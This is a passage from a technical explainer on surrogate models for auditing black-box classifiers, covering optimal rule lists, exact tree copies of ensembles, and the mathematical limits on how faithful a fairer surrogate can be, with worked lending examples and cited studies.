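Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$ and the best surrogate so far has two rules and disagrees with the black box on 70 of 1,000 applicants, for a score of 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. A new one-rule prefix disagrees with the black box on 85 applicants. Its bound is 0.085 + 0.01 = 0.095, so the search can drop it along with the millions of lists that begin with it. Another one-rule prefix disagrees on 75, for a bound of 0.085. The one-rule list could still beat 0.09, but any extension would add at least 0.01 and raise the bound to at least 0.095. CORELS therefore checks the one-rule list and ignores all the longer ones.

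Other shortcuts follow from the same objective. In an optimal list, every rule must classify at least a share $\lambda$ of the cases, because otherwise deleting it would improve the score. If several prefixes contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that the sequence in which the search goes through the prefixes affects only its speed, since every sequence leads to the same optimal score given enough time and memory.

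CORELS is useful for studying fidelity mainly because it provides a proof that its list is optimal. If it finishes and its best list has a fidelity of 88%, no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a better score on those training cases. Higher fidelity would require more rules, different conditions or another type of model. The proof does not cover new cases, so the designer still has to measure fidelity on test data.

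CORELS generally found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes, on datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases. One of its lists predicts that three kinds of people will reoffend within two years: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. Angelino and colleagues report that such lists are about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary risk score, on data from Broward County, Florida, but this comparison does not measure the lists' fidelity to COMPAS.

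The number of features is the main obstacle for CORELS. Vidal and Ferry report that it can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives a worst-case running time proportional to the number of candidate prefixes times the number of training cases, and the number of prefixes grows exponentially with the length of the list.

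The penalty can also hide refusals that an auditor would want to see. Suppose the black box refuses nine people in group B for a reason that applies to no one else. With 1,000 applicants and $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule that reproduces only those nine refusals reduces disagreement by 0.009 but adds 0.01 to the penalty, so the optimal list leaves it out. If the list approves all nine, group B's approval rate rises by more than 2 percentage points, and the surrogate understates the refusals even though the search found the optimal list.

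### Exact copies of tree ensembles

A surrogate can match the black box exactly if it is allowed to grow large enough. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that turns an ensemble of voting trees into a single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. The tree is as small as possible, measured by either depth or number of leaves, as the user chooses. Because its answers are identical to the ensemble's, it has the same parity gap in any population.

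The method relies on the fact that an ensemble of trees uses a finite number of thresholds. Together, these divide the space of possible inputs into cells, and the ensemble's answer is constant within each cell. A region is a box made up of neighboring cells. If the ensemble gives the same answer throughout a region, one leaf is enough. Otherwise the tree has to split the region, and the smallest possible depth is

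$$\Phi(\text{region}) = \min_{\text{splits}} \big\{ 1 + \max(\Phi(\text{one side}),\, \Phi(\text{other side})) \big\}.$$

The algorithm applies this formula recursively and stores the result for each region so that it never solves the same one twice. With ten features and nine thresholds on each, there are 10 billion cells and about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ regions. The algorithm skips most of the regions, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

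Vidal and colleagues tested the method on random forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives the average number of leaves for six datasets.

| Data | Forest, all ten trees | Exact tree, smallest depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Smallest-depth tree after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
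| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

For three of the datasets, including COMPAS and FICO, the tree with the fewest leaves that exactly reproduces the forest is smaller than the forest. For breast cancer, that tree has 890 leaves, too many to read as an explanation. These forests were also very small, while lenders' ensembles can contain hundreds of deeper trees.

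Much of an exact tree covers impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, because it has to match the forest even there. The pruning in the last column removes every split that has no training cases on one side. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on all the training cases, but it may differ on new ones. Vidal and colleagues measured average test accuracies of 80.4% for the forests and 80.3% for the pruned trees. For breast cancer the figures were 95.3% and 94.6%, so the two models must disagree on at least 0.7% of test cases.

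Verifying that a tree exactly copies an ensemble is also hard. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Checking a tree against another single tree is easy, because one can compare each leaf of the first with each leaf of the second and look for a pair that overlap but give different answers.

Vidal and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "x or y or not z". Given $k$ conditions, one can build an ensemble from $k$ small trees that each vote yes if their condition holds, plus $k-1$ trees that always vote no. The majority vote is yes only if all $k$ conditions hold at once. The ensemble is therefore equivalent to a single-leaf tree that always outputs no exactly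 when no assignment satisfies all the conditions, so a fast way to check equivalence would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

In practice, solvers can often complete the check for small ensembles. A faster version of Vidal and colleagues' algorithm also produces exact copies, but its trees are about 20% larger than necessary. An auditor can more easily prove that a tree is not an exact copy, because a single input for which the tree and the ensemble give different answers is enough.

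### Language-model surrogates of 32 clinical models

Most other black boxes cannot be copied exactly in a readable form. Liu and Yang's November 2026 study gives fidelity figures for long additive surrogates. They trained models on 11,749 patients from the International Stroke Trial, using 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, and measured fidelity on 7,686 later patients. They trained eight clean models, one for each combination of four model types and two outcomes, and made three flawed copies of each.

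GPT-6 Astra had to write each surrogate as a sum of single features, products of two features, and hinges, which let a feature's effect change slope at a threshold. The surrogates were in effect logistic regressions with extra terms. The analyst's surrogates had the same general form but only two products. The table gives the average $R^2$ for the log-odds ($z$ in the first section).

| Type of black box | Language model's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
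| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |

The order is mostly what one would expect from how additive each model is. An explainable boosting machine is a sum of one-feature curves with a few pairwise interactions, so an additive surrogate copies it well. The neural networks were the hardest to describe, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be. The language model's surrogates of the networks were off by 0.27 in log-odds on average, which is nearly 7 percentage points for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%.

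The language model's formulas were about three times as long as the analyst's, but they explained only about two-fifths of the variation that the analyst's had left unexplained.

The study provides little evidence that more faithful surrogates expose more flaws. Each flawed copy understated the risk for a subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an implausible jump in risk at some threshold. GPT-6 Astra had to write a list of the problems it found, separate from the surrogate, and Liu and Yang scored only that list. GPT-6 Astra found the flaws in all six flawed neural networks, whose surrogates were the least faithful. It missed only one flaw, in all three attempts, and that flaw was in a logistic regression, the type of model with the most faithful surrogates. The logistic regression treated a visuospatial disorder as lowering the risk of death. This was the smallest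 of the reversed effects planted, which probably explains the miss better than anything about the surrogate does.

Only one of the 24 flaws was missed, which is too few to estimate a relationship between fidelity and detection. But the miss illustrates that a formula can closely reproduce a model's scores without anyone noticing what is wrong with the model. A surrogate with an $R^2$ near 0.995 may well have contained the reversed effect as one term among many.

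Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real but small effects. For 15% of the 1,089, Liu and Yang could not find the reported problem in the model.

### Surrogates of language models' decisions

Researchers have also built surrogates with a language model as the black box. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four language models choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In the medical version, the models chose between drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with the goal of achieving the best five-year outcome for patients. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

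For each language model and setting, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two options on the four attributes. On new pairs of drugs, the regressions predicted 77.9% of the choices, ranging from 65.2% for the reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B to 87.8% for GPT-5-mini with little reasoning. The average across drugs, public policy and software was 80.4%. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a surrogate that always picked the first option would score about 50% for a language model with no preference for either position.

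Some of the remaining disagreement may be impossible to remove. Freedman and Toni ran each prompt three times, and a language model's answer can vary between runs. A surrogate that gives one answer per prompt cannot match all three answers when they differ. The rest of the disagreement could come from interactions between attributes, which this surrogate leaves out.

When also asked which attribute had mattered most, the language models named the one with the greatest influence in the logistic regression only 61.0% of the time. Because the regression is an imperfect surrogate, a mismatch does not show whether the model's answer or the regression was wrong.

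In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for numerical estimates of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 20,000 invented patients, each described by 20 risk factors. Linear regressions on the risk factors explained between 68.3% and 87.6% of the variation in the estimates. All three language models are now well out of date, so the method is more interesting than the figures.

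In a second experiment, Han and colleagues used surrogates to measure how race affected language models' estimates of kidney function. Doctors estimate kidney function from age, sex and blood creatinine, and an older equation raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. Medical experts have since rejected that adjustment because it can hide kidney disease. With the other inputs held constant, the models' estimates were higher for Black patients than for white ones, by 15.3% for GPT-4, 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

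This worked because Han and colleagues suspected the problem and included race as an input. They warn that a surrogate with the wrong inputs could miss a bias.

Two of the advantages that Han and colleagues claim for their surrogates may not be advantages in an audit. First, the surrogates' outputs were smooth, while the language models' answers clustered around particular values. Smoothness may make a surrogate more useful to a doctor, but an auditor wants the surrogate to reproduce the clusters. Second, Han and colleagues support the surrogates' relevance by showing that they predict real heart attacks and strokes slightly better than two standard risk scores, which is evidence of accuracy rather than fidelity.

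### Fidelity against size

Size alone predicts fidelity poorly. TREPAN's four trees were about the same size, yet their fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, so the network and the data evidently mattered more. Only the two stroke surrogates allow a direct comparison of a short and a long formula for the same black boxes, and those formulas differ in form as well as length. The table has no row for CORELS because Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy, not fidelity. The section on measured trade-offs includes fidelities for rule lists from a study of four datasets. Label agreement and $R^2$ values are not comparable with each other.

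| Surrogate | Black box and data | Average size, unless stated otherwise | Fidelity | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREPAN tree | Neural network, heart disease | 11.8 internal nodes | 94.1% | Label agreement, test cases |
| TREPAN tree | Neural network, promoters | 9.2 internal nodes | 85.7% | Label agreement, test cases |
| TREPAN tree | Neural network, protein-coding DNA | 10.0 internal nodes | 92.4% | Label agreement, test cases |
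| TREPAN tree | Neural network, congressional votes | 11.2 internal nodes | 95.9% | Label agreement, test cases |
| Exact tree, fewest leaves | Forests of ten small trees, six datasets | 227 leaves | 100% | Label agreement, all possible inputs |
| Exact tree after pruning | The same forests | 33 leaves | 100% | Label agreement, training cases only |
| Analyst's additive formula | 32 clinical models, stroke patients | 42 terms | 0.959 | $R^2$ of log-odds, test patients |
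| Language model's formula | The same 32 models | 128 terms (median) | 0.976 | $R^2$ of log-odds, test patients |
| Logistic regression | Four language models, choices between drugs | 4 attributes (fixed) | 77.9% | Label agreement, new pairs |
| Linear regression | Three language models, cardiovascular risk of invented patients | 20 risk factors (fixed) | 0.683 to 0.876 | $R^2$ of estimated risk, cases used for fitting |

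## The least fidelity a fairer surrogate must lose

A surrogate with a smaller parity gap than the black box must differ from it on some decisions, because the gap depends only on people's groups and the decisions about them. The smallest possible number of differing decisions is easy to calculate and is the same for trees, logistic regressions and rule lists.

### Signed errors and the parity gap

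Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved an identity that links a surrogate's errors to its parity gap. Score the surrogate's error on each person as +1 if it approves someone whom the black box refuses, −1 if it refuses someone whom the black box approves, and 0 if the two agree. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the mean signed errors in the two groups. For this calculation, let the gap be group A's approval rate minus group B's, so that it can be negative. Then

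$$\text{gap}(s) - \text{gap}(b) = m_A - m_B.$$

In each group, the surrogate's approval rate equals the black box's approval rate plus the mean signed error. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's proves the identity. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any two models on the same cases, although Balagopalan and colleagues describe it as valid for surrogates trained to imitate the black box closely. They also checked it numerically on decision trees, and the two sides matched.

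The gap depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number. The earlier surrogate that approves 70 extra people in group B has $m_A = 0$ and $m_B = 70/400 = 0.175$, so its gap is 0.025 rather than the black box's 0.20. If it instead wrongly approved 35 people in group B and wrongly refused 35 others in that group, its fidelity would still be 93%, but $m_B$ would be zero and its gap would equal the black box's.

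Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, propose that a surrogate preserves group fairness if its value on the chosen fairness measure is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the black box's. For the parity gap, this holds if the surrogate's mean signed errors for the two groups are within $\epsilon$ of each other. High fidelity is one way to achieve this, but a surrogate with many errors can too, if they balance out.

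### The limit on fidelity

Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the shares of each group on which the surrogate and the black box disagree. A group's mean signed error cannot exceed its disagreement rate in size, and the two are equal only if all the errors in the group go the same way. To change the gap by $d$, a surrogate therefore needs

$$d = \lvert m_A - m_B \rvert \le D_A + D_B.$$

Overall disagreement is the average of $D_A$ and $D_B$, weighted by group size. A disagreement in the smaller group changes that group's approval rate more, so fewer of them are enough. If $w$ is the smaller group's share of all cases, then

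$$\text{fidelity} \le 1 - w\,d.$$

Kamiran and Calders (2011) derived the same limit in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* while studying how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become less discriminatory.

At the lender, group B is the smaller group, with 40% of applicants. Halving the gap of 0.20 means $d = 0.10$, so the surrogate must differ from the black box on at least 0.4 × 0.10 = 4% of applicants, or 40 people. To close the gap completely, it must differ on at least 80 people.

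| How the surrogate differs from the black box | Gap halved to 0.10 | Gap closed | Total approvals with the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves more people in group B | 40 people, 96.0% fidelity | 80 people, 92.0% fidelity | 500 |
| Refuses more people in group A | 60 people, 94.0% fidelity | 120 people, 88.0% fidelity | 300 |
| Does both equally often | 48 people, 95.2% fidelity | 96 people, 90.4% fidelity | 420 |

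The last row applies if the total number of approvals must stay the same, for example because the lender has a fixed budget. Kamiran and Calders showed that the minimum disagreement is then $2\,w_A w_B\,d$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of all cases. Each extra approval in group B requires an extra refusal in group A, and closing the gap takes 48 such pairs. An auditor who knows that the black box approves 420 people can check a surrogate by counting its approvals, because the surrogate that closes the gap with the fewest changes approves 500.

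Auditors can also use the limit in reverse, to bound how far a surrogate understates the black box's gap. If a surrogate has fidelity $F$, measured on the same population as the gap, the black box's gap can exceed the surrogate's by at most $(1-F)/w$. When the smaller group makes up 40% of cases, that is 0.175 at 93% fidelity, which equals the difference in the 70-person example, and 0.025 at 99%. But when the smaller group makes up only 5% of cases, a surrogate with 99% fidelity can still understate the gap by 0.20, and at 95% fidelity the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

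### The matching limit for accuracy

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a similar result for accuracy. For any classifier, the error rates in the two groups satisfy

$$\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B \ge \text{base-rate gap} - \text{parity gap},$$

where the base-rate gap is the difference between the groups' shares of positive true outcomes. If we replace the true outcomes with the black box's answers, the error rates become disagreement rates and the base-rate gap becomes the black box's parity gap. The right-hand side is then the reduction in the gap, so the formula becomes $D_A + D_B \ge d$.

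The formula adds the two error rates without weighting them by group size, so at least one group's rate must be half the total or more. At the lender, a surrogate with no parity gap must disagree with the black box on at least 10% of one group. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can still be small if the group with the high error rate is small. They use an extreme case to show that their limit is tight, and a similar case applies to surrogates. Suppose a black box approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and group B makes up 5% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone has no parity gap and 95% fidelity, but it disagrees with the black box on everyone in group B.

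*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) extends the result to models that predict numbers and gives a lower limit on the sum of the two groups' average errors. This limit concerns scores, so it does not apply to the parity gap in decisions, which can change a lot when scores near the cut-off change slightly.

### When a surrogate can reach the limit

A surrogate reaches the limit only if all its errors go in the same direction and fall in the smaller group (when the groups are equal in size, they can fall in either). The surrogate can approve any 80 of the 280 applicants in group B whom the black box refused, as long as it matches the black box on everyone else.

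A surrogate can single out people in group B most easily when group membership is one of its inputs, and the optimal changes that Kamiran and Calders describe depend on it. Without it, the surrogate needs other features that identify group B, and these usually include some people in group A too. Suppose a rule approves people whom the black box refuses, and 80% of them are in group B. The rule also raises group A's approval rate, so closing the gap now requires approving 120 of these people, 96 in group B and 24 in group A, and fidelity falls to 88%. If only 60% are in group B, it requires approving 240, and fidelity falls to 76%. At 40%, which is group B's share of all applicants, the rule raises both approval rates equally and never closes the gap.

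Methods for making models fairer often change more decisions than necessary. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared a neural network with fairer models produced by several methods and tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness. The same arithmetic of changed decisions applies to these models, although they were built to replace the network rather than explain it. On COMPAS data, the methods that targeted the parity gap changed between 14% and 31% of decisions. On US census data, more than 37% of one method's changes and 15% of another's did nothing to reduce the gap, because they favored the advantaged group or went against the disadvantaged one. Krco and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may have helped accuracy. At the lender, if 15% of the changes in group B were refusals instead of approvals, closing the gap would take about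 114 changes rather than 80.

The methods also affected different people. On each of five datasets, among people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by every method.

A surrogate trained without any fairness goal can also end up close to the limit. Dai and colleagues describe a black box that approves members of a minority group if a certain feature is above 6 and members of the majority if it is above 5. A surrogate with one cut-off for everyone cannot reproduce both. If the groups were equal in size, the best cut-off would be around 5.5, with errors in both groups. When the minority made up 27% of the population, LIME put the cut-off close to 5. Nearly all of its errors would then be wrongful approvals in the minority, the pattern that changes the gap most for a given loss of fidelity.

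Some researchers measure unfairness by the ratio of the two groups' approval rates instead of the difference. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, proved that a given number of changed decisions improves this ratio most if they are all new approvals in the disadvantaged group or all new refusals in the other group. The lender's ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Forty extra approvals in group B raise it to 0.80, while 40 extra refusals in group A raise it only to 0.69.

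Di Gennaro and colleagues' training method must also preserve accuracy and cannot use group membership when it makes decisions. In an example on COMPAS data, it changed 8% of predictions and raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.78. The lender could make the same improvement by approving 36 more applicants in group B, which would change 3.6% of decisions, although its group sizes and approval rates differ from those in the COMPAS data.

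### Total disagreement and extra loss

The lower limit applies to the surrogate's total disagreement with the black box, not to the extra disagreement caused by a fairness constraint, which caps the surrogate's unfairness during training. The extra disagreement can be much smaller, because most readable surrogates already disagree with the black box on some cases without the constraint.

Suppose the lender's most faithful surrogate has 92% fidelity and is wrong about 48 people in group A and 32 in group B. In each group, half of its errors are wrongful approvals and half are wrongful refusals, so both mean signed errors are zero and its gap is 0.20, the same as the black box's. A different surrogate might be right about all 80 of these people but wrongly approve 80 others in group B. It would also have 92% fidelity but no gap, so the fairness constraint would not reduce fidelity. If the most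 faithful surrogate instead had 97% fidelity, closing the gap would lower fidelity by at least 5 percentage points, because no surrogate without a gap can exceed 92%.

A readable surrogate with exactly the right errors may not exist. In the worst case, the surrogate keeps its 80 old errors and adds 80 new ones, so its fidelity falls to 84%. Kamiran and Calders analyzed an intermediate case for accuracy. If the changed decisions are unrelated to the existing errors, some changes correct a mistake, and a classifier with accuracy $a$ loses on average only $2a-1$ times as much accuracy as a perfect one. The same reasoning applies to fidelity. Changing 80 of the 92% surrogate's refusals in group B at random would fix about 5 old errors and create about 75 new ones, so fidelity would fall to about 85%.

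The loss is smaller if the changes fall on borderline cases. Kamiran and Calders tested this on census data with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor model and a naive Bayes classifier. They gave each group its own cut-off, which changed the least certain predictions first and preserved considerably more accuracy than changing predictions at random.

Suppose a surrogate tree matches the black box on everyone outside one leaf, which contains 80 applicants from group B and 20 from group A. The black box approves 36 of the 80 and 9 of the 20, but the tree has to give all 100 the same answer.

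| Tree's answer in the leaf | Disagreements | Fidelity | Tree's parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 45 | 95.5% | 0.275 |
| Approve | 55 | 94.5% | 0.108 |

Changing the answer in one leaf lowers fidelity by 1 percentage point and reduces the tree's gap by 0.167. The original tree overstates the black box's gap of 0.20, and the fairer tree understates it. A company could truthfully report that the fairer tree is only one point less faithful than the best tree, but an auditor would learn little from this. The total disagreement of 5.5% is more useful because it means that the black box's gap could be up to 0.138 larger than the tree's.

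Zhao and Gordon's experiment with US census data illustrates the same difference for accuracy. Without fairness training, their neural network misclassified the incomes of 15.7% of people and had a parity gap of 0.189 between men and women. Fairness training reduced the gap to 0.032, while the error rate rose only to 16.6%. A perfect classifier would have started with a gap of 0.197 and lost at least 5.4 percentage points of accuracy in reaching 0.032. The strongest setting reduced the gap only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the error rate to 20.1%. The theoretical limit barely changes between those two gaps, so the additional 3.5 points must have come from the training method.

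This slack helps explain the range of fairness that Hinns and colleagues noted among surrogates of comparable fidelity. The fidelity-unfairness curves in the next section measure how much slack real surrogates have.

### Equal opportunity

Only disagreements about people with a positive true outcome can change the equal opportunity gap, and Balagopalan and colleagues note that the corresponding identity would contain only the errors on those people. The same steps as before then give

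$$\text{fidelity} \le 1 - w^{+} d,$$

where $d$ is now the change in the equal opportunity gap. To find $w^{+}$, take the people in each group who would repay, express them as a share of all applicants, and use the smaller of the two shares.

In one of the situations described in the first section, half of each group would repay and the equal opportunity gap is 0.35. The 200 people in group B who would repay make up 20% of all applicants. Closing the gap therefore requires changing at least 0.20 × 0.35 = 7% of decisions, or 70 decisions, which limits fidelity to 93%. Closing it through group A instead would require changing 105 decisions.

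The surrogate that approves 70 extra people in group B has exactly this fidelity. Its equal opportunity gap is zero if all 70 would repay and still 0.35 if none would, but its parity gap is 0.025 either way. Telling these cases apart requires the true outcomes.

The minimum loss of fidelity is smaller when positive outcomes are rare. If only 40 people in group B would repay, a surrogate could close an equal opportunity gap of 0.35 by changing 14 decisions, which would leave its fidelity at 98.6%.

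Predictive equality works the same way, except that only people with a negative true outcome count. For equalized odds, the surrogate has to close both gaps, and its minimum loss is the sum of the two minimums because nobody has both outcomes. In the example, the false positive rates are 0.10 in group A and 0.05 in group B, so the surrogate also has to approve 10 more people in group B who would not repay, which brings the total to 80.

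Closing the parity gap can also make a surrogate violate equalized odds, even when the black box satisfies it. In the other situation from the first section, half of group A but only a quarter of group B would repay, and the black box satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a parity gap of 0.20. A surrogate can still close that gap by approving 80 more people in group B. But the black box refuses only 10 people there who would repay, so at least 70 of the 80 would not. The false positive rate in group B rises from 0.10 to at least 0.33, while group A's stays at 0.10.

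## Measured trade-offs between fidelity and fairness

The theoretical limit assumes a surrogate that makes exactly the right errors, and a short tree or rule list may not be able to. To measure what real surrogates lose, researchers train them to disagree with the black box as rarely as possible while their unfairness stays within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,s(x_i) \neq b(x_i)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{unfairness}(s) \le \epsilon.$$

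Solving the problem for one unfairness limit gives one surrogate and its fidelity. Repeating this for many limits traces the fidelity-unfairness curve, which shows the highest fidelity reached at each permitted level of unfairness. Any surrogate that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one, so the best possible fidelity never falls as the limit loosens. It is never below the constant-answer baseline, because a surrogate that always gives the same answer satisfies every limit.

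Training a fair surrogate is the same problem as training a fair classifier, except that the surrogate learns from the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes. Researchers can therefore use existing tools for fair learning.

### The reductions method

Most algorithms for training trees and logistic regressions cannot enforce a limit on unfairness, but many can give some cases more weight than others. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) introduced the reductions method, which uses these weights to enforce the limit.

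Suppose the lender's surrogate has to minimize

$$\text{disagreement} + \lambda \times (\text{parity gap} - \epsilon),$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty on the gap. Each approval in group A raises the gap by 1/600, and each approval in group B lowers it by 1/400. Since one disagreement is 1/1,000 of the applicants, an approval in group A costs as much as an extra $1.67\lambda$ disagreements, and an approval in group B saves $2.5\lambda$.

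The tree leaf from the previous section, with 80 applicants from group B and 20 from group A, shows the effect. Refusing everyone in the leaf causes 45 disagreements and approving everyone causes 55. With the penalty, approving everyone costs

$$55 + 20 \times 1.67\lambda - 80 \times 2.5\lambda \approx 55 - 167\lambda.$$

When $\lambda = 0.03$, approval has a loss of about 50, so the tree still predicts refusal. When $\lambda = 0.09$, the loss is about 40, so the tree predicts approval, and its parity gap falls from 0.275 to 0.108.

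The algorithm adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ during training, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. After training a surrogate, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the surrogate's gap exceeds the limit, lowers it if the gap is below the limit, and trains again. It stops when neither a different penalty nor a different surrogate would improve the average result by more than a set tolerance.

The output is a weighted mixture of the surrogates from all the rounds. For each case, it picks one surrogate at random, according to the weights, and gives that surrogate's answer. Agarwal and colleagues use a mixture because it allows better trade-offs than a single surrogate. With a limit of 0.20 on the gap, only the tree that approves the leaf is fair enough, and its fidelity is 94.5%. A mixture that uses the refusing tree 55% of the time and the approving tree 45% has an expected gap of 0.20 and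 an expected fidelity of 95.05%.

Such a mixture is probably no longer a readable surrogate. An auditor can read both trees, but she can't tell which one will decide a particular case. The resulting model can give different answers for identical data, according to *Mitigation*, part of the documentation for Fairlearn, a software library that implements the method. The mixture can also contain many models. *FIFA* (2022) notes that a computer has to store all the intermediate models to make predictions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that a large mixture may be difficult to describe, and uses a further optimization step to cut its mixture to at most two models.

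Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that returns a single model. It tries a grid of penalties and keeps the model with the preferred trade-off, but this model is somewhat less accurate or slightly violates the limit.

In Fairlearn, the limit applies to the difference between each group's approval rate and the overall rate, so the gap between the groups can be up to twice the limit. At the lender, group B's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.6 times the parity gap, so a limit of 0.10 permits a gap of 0.167. A researcher therefore has to measure the trained surrogate's gap rather than assume it equals the limit.

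Agarwal and colleagues prove that their mixture is close to the best possible, provided the training algorithm finds the best model for every set of weights. Greedy tree algorithms don't guarantee this, and logistic regression minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of disagreements. The method is still in use, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to decisions with more than two possible answers.

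In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments, which used true outcomes, the error rate varied much less than the unfairness. Most methods removed much of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy, though the clearest exception was on Dutch census data.

### FairCORELS

An exact search can check the unfairness of each rule list directly, so rule lists do not need a mixture. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) adapts CORELS in this way to create FairCORELS, which accepts a list as the best so far only if its unfairness is within the limit.

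CORELS's lower bound on a prefix's score remains valid, so the search can still discard prefixes that cannot lead to a better rule list. But it cannot discard a prefix merely because its list is too unfair, since later rules may make the list fairer.

The fairness limit also slows the search. Suppose the best list without a limit has two rules and 70 disagreements, giving a score of 0.09, but its parity gap is 0.18 and the limit is 0.10. The best list found within the limit has three rules and 85 disagreements, giving a score of 0.085 + 0.03 = 0.115. CORELS would discard any prefix with a bound of 0.09 or more, while FairCORELS must keep those with bounds up to 0.115. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues name bounds on unfairness as a goal for future work. In their experiments, they stopped the search at four million prefixes, so it did not always prove that the list was optimal.

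They give examples of lists that predict whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000. These lists learned from true incomes and were not surrogates, but they show how a limit can change the reasons a model gives:

| Rule | Without a limit | With a limit on the parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Capital gains of at least 5,119: high income | Capital gains of at least 5,119: high income |
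| 2 | Single: low | Not in a professional occupation: low |
| 3 | Private employer and bachelor's degree: high | Private employer and over 50 hours a week: low |
| 4 | Master's degree or doctorate: high | Aged 36 to 61: high |
| 5 | Capital loss of 1,882 to 1,978: high | (none) |
| Default | Low | Low |
| Accuracy | 82.9% | 80.1% |
| Parity gap (men and women) | 0.091 | 0.019 |

The limit removed most of the gap but lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. It also produced a strange third rule, which predicts a low income for people who work more than 50 hours a week. Such long hours are hardly a reason to expect a low income. Most people who work them are men, so the rule was probably kept because it lowers the share of men with a high predicted income. An auditor who finds a rule that makes little sense should check how it affects the gap.

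### Surrogates of four black boxes on four datasets

Aïvodji and colleagues made the most extensive measurements of the trade-off in a 2021 study. On each of four datasets, they trained four black boxes: a deep neural network, a random forest, and two boosted ensembles, AdaBoost and XGBoost. The last column gives the range of the black boxes' parity gaps.

| Dataset | Records | What the black box predicts | Groups | Parity gap |
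| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Marketing | 41,175 | Whether a bank customer opens a term deposit | Aged 30 to 60, and everyone else | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | Default by a credit card user | Women and men | 0.02 to 0.03 |

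They used 67% of each dataset to train the black boxes, 16.5% as the suing group, on which they trained the surrogates, and 16.5% for testing. For each black box and each fairness measure, they trained surrogates at 300 limits between 0 and 1 and kept those that no other surrogate beat on both fidelity and unfairness. They averaged the results over ten random splits. The rule lists came from FairCORELS, and the trees and logistic regressions came from Fairlearn's implementation of the reductions method.

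The trees and logistic regressions were therefore mixtures, unless one model received all the weight. Aïvodji and colleagues don't report how many models the mixtures contained or how deep the trees were, so the fidelities for trees and logistic regressions may overstate what a single readable model can do. This problem doesn't affect the rule lists.

The study's best-known result concerns logistic regressions that were at most half as unfair as the black boxes they explained. Across all black boxes and fairness measures, their fidelity exceeded 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit. On all four datasets, fidelity was lowest when the parity gap was limited.

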